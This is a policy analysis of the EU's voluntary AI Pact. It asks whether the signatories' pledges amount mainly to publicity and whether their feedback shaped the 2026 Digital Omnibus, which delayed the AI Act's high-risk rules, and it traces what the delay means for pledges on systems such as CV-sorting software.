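The accord is too recent for anyone to know whether such promises work. On paper, its checks are stronger than the Pact's, because an external auditor could notice if an employer left the CV ranker off its list of high-risk systems. Six of the world's best-known technology companies can easily pay for an auditor, but the Pact's signatories include firms with fewer than sixteen employees. Even these firms could publish, at almost no cost, how many AI systems they had mapped and how many were high-risk.

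## What did companies and the Commission gain from the Pact?

A company that signs the pledges is listed on a European Commission web page alongside Microsoft and Airbus. In return, it promises efforts that outsiders mostly cannot check. The Commission's own description of the scheme partly supports the view that the Pact is mainly publicity.

### The case for calling it publicity

The European Commission says on its page about the Pact that it helps signatories understand the AI Act and prepare for it, increases the "visibility and credibility" of their safeguards, and builds trust in AI. But a company can get most of the practical help without signing, because the webinars and the wider network are open to everyone. Signing adds workshops for companies and a place on the public list, so publicity is a large part of what a signatory gains.

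Credibility is the most questionable part of the offer. A safeguard normally becomes more credible when someone independent has tested it, and the Pact provides for no tests. Customers who trust a company more because it is on the list are relying on the Commission's reputation, although the Commission has not vouched for anything the company does.

The Commission could easily make the list more informative by adding the optional pledges it leaves out. It already has permission, because signatories agree in the text of the pledges (EU AI Office, 2024) that the AI Office may publish which commitments they intend to meet.

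Companies also risk little if they do nothing. Jennings-Trace, in *Some of the world's biggest tech firms have signed up*, pointed out that signatories face no penalty for ignoring the pledges. The obvious sanction would be removal from the list, but there is no sign that the Commission has ever removed a company for failing to report or deliver. The Commission's *AI-pakten*, the Swedish version of its Pact page, preserves the April 2025 list of about 200 signatories. By July 2026 only one of them, The AI Solution Group, was no longer listed, and the Commission gave no reason. The firm may have closed, changed its name or asked to leave. Several reports were probably overdue by December 2025, so if the Commission removed companies for missing the deadline, more names would probably have disappeared.

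Hardly anyone seems to have campaigned against the Pact on these grounds. The German news site heise online came close in *Preparing for AI Act*, when it remarked that companies often join such schemes to avoid stricter requirements and sanctions. Companies couldn't avoid the AI Act by signing the Pact, because the Act was already law when the first of them signed and no pledge could replace it. But they could still hope to influence when and how it would apply to them.

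Publicity can also do some good, because a company has more to lose if it is caught breaking a public promise. But this only works if outsiders can tell when a promise is broken. Users can see whether a chatbot tells them it is a machine or whether an AI-generated video has a label, but not whether an employer has mapped its CV-sorting software. Public attention can therefore help enforce some of the optional pledges, but it does little to enforce the three core ones that every signatory makes.

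### What the two sides learned

The Pact gave companies practical help, especially small firms without specialists in AI law. The European Commission used the Pact's webinars to develop two wider services, an online information platform about the AI Act and a help desk. The Commission compiled the help desk's list of frequently asked questions partly from questions asked in the webinars. The list covers topics such as AI agents, which can take actions in other software, though the Commission acknowledges that people use the term inconsistently.

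The Commission also learns from these questions which parts of the law confuse people trying to apply it, including to technology that has changed since the EU wrote the rules. Signatories gave the Commission more specific feedback on compliance and its cost, too.

The Commission also had a political interest in the Pact. heise online described it as Thierry Breton's flagship project and questioned whether the next Commission would still care about it after his resignation. The next Commission did, and in December 2025 called the Pact "a key driver of early preparation" for the AI Act. A growing list of well-known companies let the Commission show that industry was cooperating with a law that many companies criticised. Both sides therefore had an interest in presenting the Pact as a success, and little reason to examine the results closely.

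Signing also brings a company into contact with the AI Office, which will supervise some signatories. There is little sign that the office has gone easy on signatories, though it could be tempted to because they make its scheme look good. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported in November that the Commission was questioning both OpenAI, a signatory, and Anthropic, which never signed, about safety incidents. This is only one case, but it does not suggest that signing protects a company from scrutiny.

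### The law the signatories helped to change

Influence over the AI Act itself would benefit companies much more than a place on a list. The European Commission says that feedback on implementation "informed" its proposal for the Digital Omnibus on AI, the regulation that amended the AI Act in 2026, and counts this among the Pact's main achievements.

The Commission presented the proposal on 19 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including organisational requirement entered into force* (2026). The European Parliament voted on 16 June 2026, according to its *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The Council, which represents the member states, adopted the law on 29 June, according to the Official Journal text of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Marcelin's *AI Act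 – Implementation timeline* (2026), a briefing from Parliament's research service, gives 29 May, which must be a mistake because Parliament had not yet voted. The regulation entered into force on 27 July, six days before the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring were due to apply.

| Rules | Original date | Date after the Digital Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
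| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on AI for sexual images without consent or child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

The delay is sixteen months for stand-alone systems like CV-sorting software and a year for AI in regulated products. The Commission had wanted to link the start of the high-risk rules to the readiness of supporting measures such as standards, but the final law sets fixed dates instead (A&O Shearman, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Fixed dates are easier for companies to plan around, but the rules may now start before all the standards are finished.

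The Digital Omnibus also weakened the duty on AI literacy. Providers and deployers must still support their staff's AI literacy, but the new Article 4 says they need not guarantee "any specific level" for any individual. A&O Shearman calls this an obligation of means rather than a purely voluntary model. Employers therefore have to act, but those that train their recruiters properly comply with the law even if a recruiter learns little.

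The literacy duty is now much like the pledge, except that it is binding. The Commission must also publish practical examples of how to comply, much as it was already doing with the literacy practices it collected from signatories.

### How much influence did the Pact have?

The Commission's statement doesn't show how much signatories' feedback mattered. The Commission has not published the feedback, so outsiders can't compare what companies asked for with what it proposed. It presented its proposal almost four weeks before the event at which it announced that it had received 105 reports. Any reports that arrived in those weeks came too late to shape the proposal, although earlier reports, workshops or webinars may have done so. The Commission also credits feedback from "AI Pact members", which could include organisations that never signed a pledge.

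The European Union gives other reasons for the delay in the regulation's recitals. It blames late standards and the slow creation of the national authorities and procedures for checking high-risk systems, which it says made compliance more burdensome than expected. The recitals also mention consultations with stakeholders, but not the Pact.

The lack of technical standards was a serious problem. Standards translate the law's general requirements into technical specifications, and a high-risk system that meets them is presumed to comply with the corresponding requirements. According to Marcelin, the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for them in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. The bodies missed this deadline and then another in August 2025. The first standard, on how providers manage quality, appeared only in October 2026, and the rest were still in development. Signatories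 also complained about the lack of standards, but the Commission already knew about the delay because it had set the deadlines itself.

The Commission was also trying to cut regulation more generally. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) traces the Omnibus to a February 2025 plan to reduce burdens on businesses and administrations. It cites the Draghi report on European competitiveness, which warned that excessive regulation can hold back EU companies. The Commission published the February plan less than five months after the first companies signed the pledges and long before their reports were due.

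Companies also had other ways to reach the Commission. In 2023, Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* reported that 86% of senior Commission officials' meetings on AI that year had been with industry. Google's chief executive met three commissioners. A company with that access did not need the Pact to complain about deadlines. The Pact probably made more difference to small signatories, whose managers rarely meet a commissioner.

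Some campaigners see companies' wider lobbying as the real problem. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU: NGOs accuse technology companies* reports that the lobbying watchdogs Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl accused technology companies and their associations of pressing the EU to weaken human rights protections. This accusation covers much more than the Pact, and the EU could have had good reasons for a delay that companies also lobbied for.

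The high-risk rules would very probably have changed without the Pact. It more plausibly influenced the rules on AI literacy, the subject on which signatories had shared the most experience. According to the recitals, "experience shared by stakeholders" showed that the stricter duty did not suit every company. But even this link is uncertain. The Commission reported strong progress on literacy among signatories, which does not suggest that they found the duty too heavy. The recitals also focus mainly on smaller firms, while many signatories are large technology companies.

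### Was the delay justified?

Signatories' feedback is biased because companies pay for compliance, while much of the harm from delay falls on other people. A signatory can tell the Commission what it spends on documenting its CV-sorting software, but an applicant whom the software wrongly rejected may not know that it exists and has no part in the pledges. Organisations that might speak for her can join the Pact's open network, but they don't submit reports on how the pledges affect people like her.

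The EU has a more balanced forum, the AI Act Advisory Forum, which elected two co-chairs in November 2026, one for commercial and one for non-commercial views. According to Uuk, the commercial co-chair is an executive at Starkdata, a Portuguese AI company that also signed the pledges. The non-commercial co-chair works for the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, a civil society organisation. There is no evidence that the Pact helped Starkdata win this role.

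Uuk also reported that in November 2026 civil society groups were still urging EU leaders to back full enforcement of the AI Act. The basic objection to the delay is that employers can use CV-sorting software now, but applicants must wait another sixteen months for the protections the EU had planned for them. The EU agreed on these rules because it considered such systems risky, and the delay in the standards does not make them less so.

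The case for waiting is also reasonable. Without standards, a small provider might have to pay consultants to guess what the law requires, then rebuild its system when the standards appear. The authorities were also late, which made this worse. These are reasons to delay the high-risk rules, but they don't show that the rules are too strict. The EU made that argument only about the literacy duty.

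### What the delay does to the pledges

Each pledge lasts until the relevant part of the AI Act applies, so when the Omnibus delayed the rules on high-risk systems, it also extended the pledges on them. A company that signed on 25 September 2024 expected its mapping pledge to last about 22 months for uses such as hiring, but it now lasts about 38. Other companies can also keep signing until the Act fully applies in August 2028.

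The pledges on chatbots and AI-generated content now add little to what the law requires. Most of the transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026, and the grace period for marking content from older systems ended on 2 December. A company that pledged to tell people when they are talking to a machine now generally has to do so by law.

The pledges on high-risk systems have become more important because the law will not require the same things until December 2027. Until then, an employer has no duty under the AI Act's high-risk rules to put a competent person in charge of its CV ranker or to tell workers' representatives about it. An employer that made the optional pledges on these points has at least promised to try to do both.

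The delay will also have a lasting effect on some older systems. Under the amended Article 111, a system already on the market when the high-risk rules start to apply will be exempt unless its design later changes significantly. The cut-off has moved with the start date, so if a supplier launches a CV ranker in early 2027 and never changes it much, neither the supplier nor a private employer using it will have to follow those rules. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. The employer's pledges on high-risk systems will also have expired by then, although data protection and discrimination law will still apply. Suppliers often update software, so this gap may close quickly for many products, but only significant design changes will bring a system under the rules.

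At the same time, companies have less reason to keep their pledges. In September 2024 a compliance officer could argue that the work would be compulsory in less than two years. The delay makes it easier for managers to put the work off. Companies that waited also benefit, because they kept their money for longer and will have better guidance when they start. Some companies that started early may have to redo work they did before the standards existed.

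Companies that started early still have some advantages. An employer that has already mapped its systems can use the extra time to test its CV ranker for bias or negotiate better terms with the supplier. It also knows when the rules will apply, although the EU could move the date again.

But suppliers keep adding AI features to existing software, so a map from 2025 will be out of date by December 2027 unless someone maintains it. The pledges provide for only one report, which was due by December 2025 for the first signatories, so those companies can let their work lapse for almost two years without reporting again.
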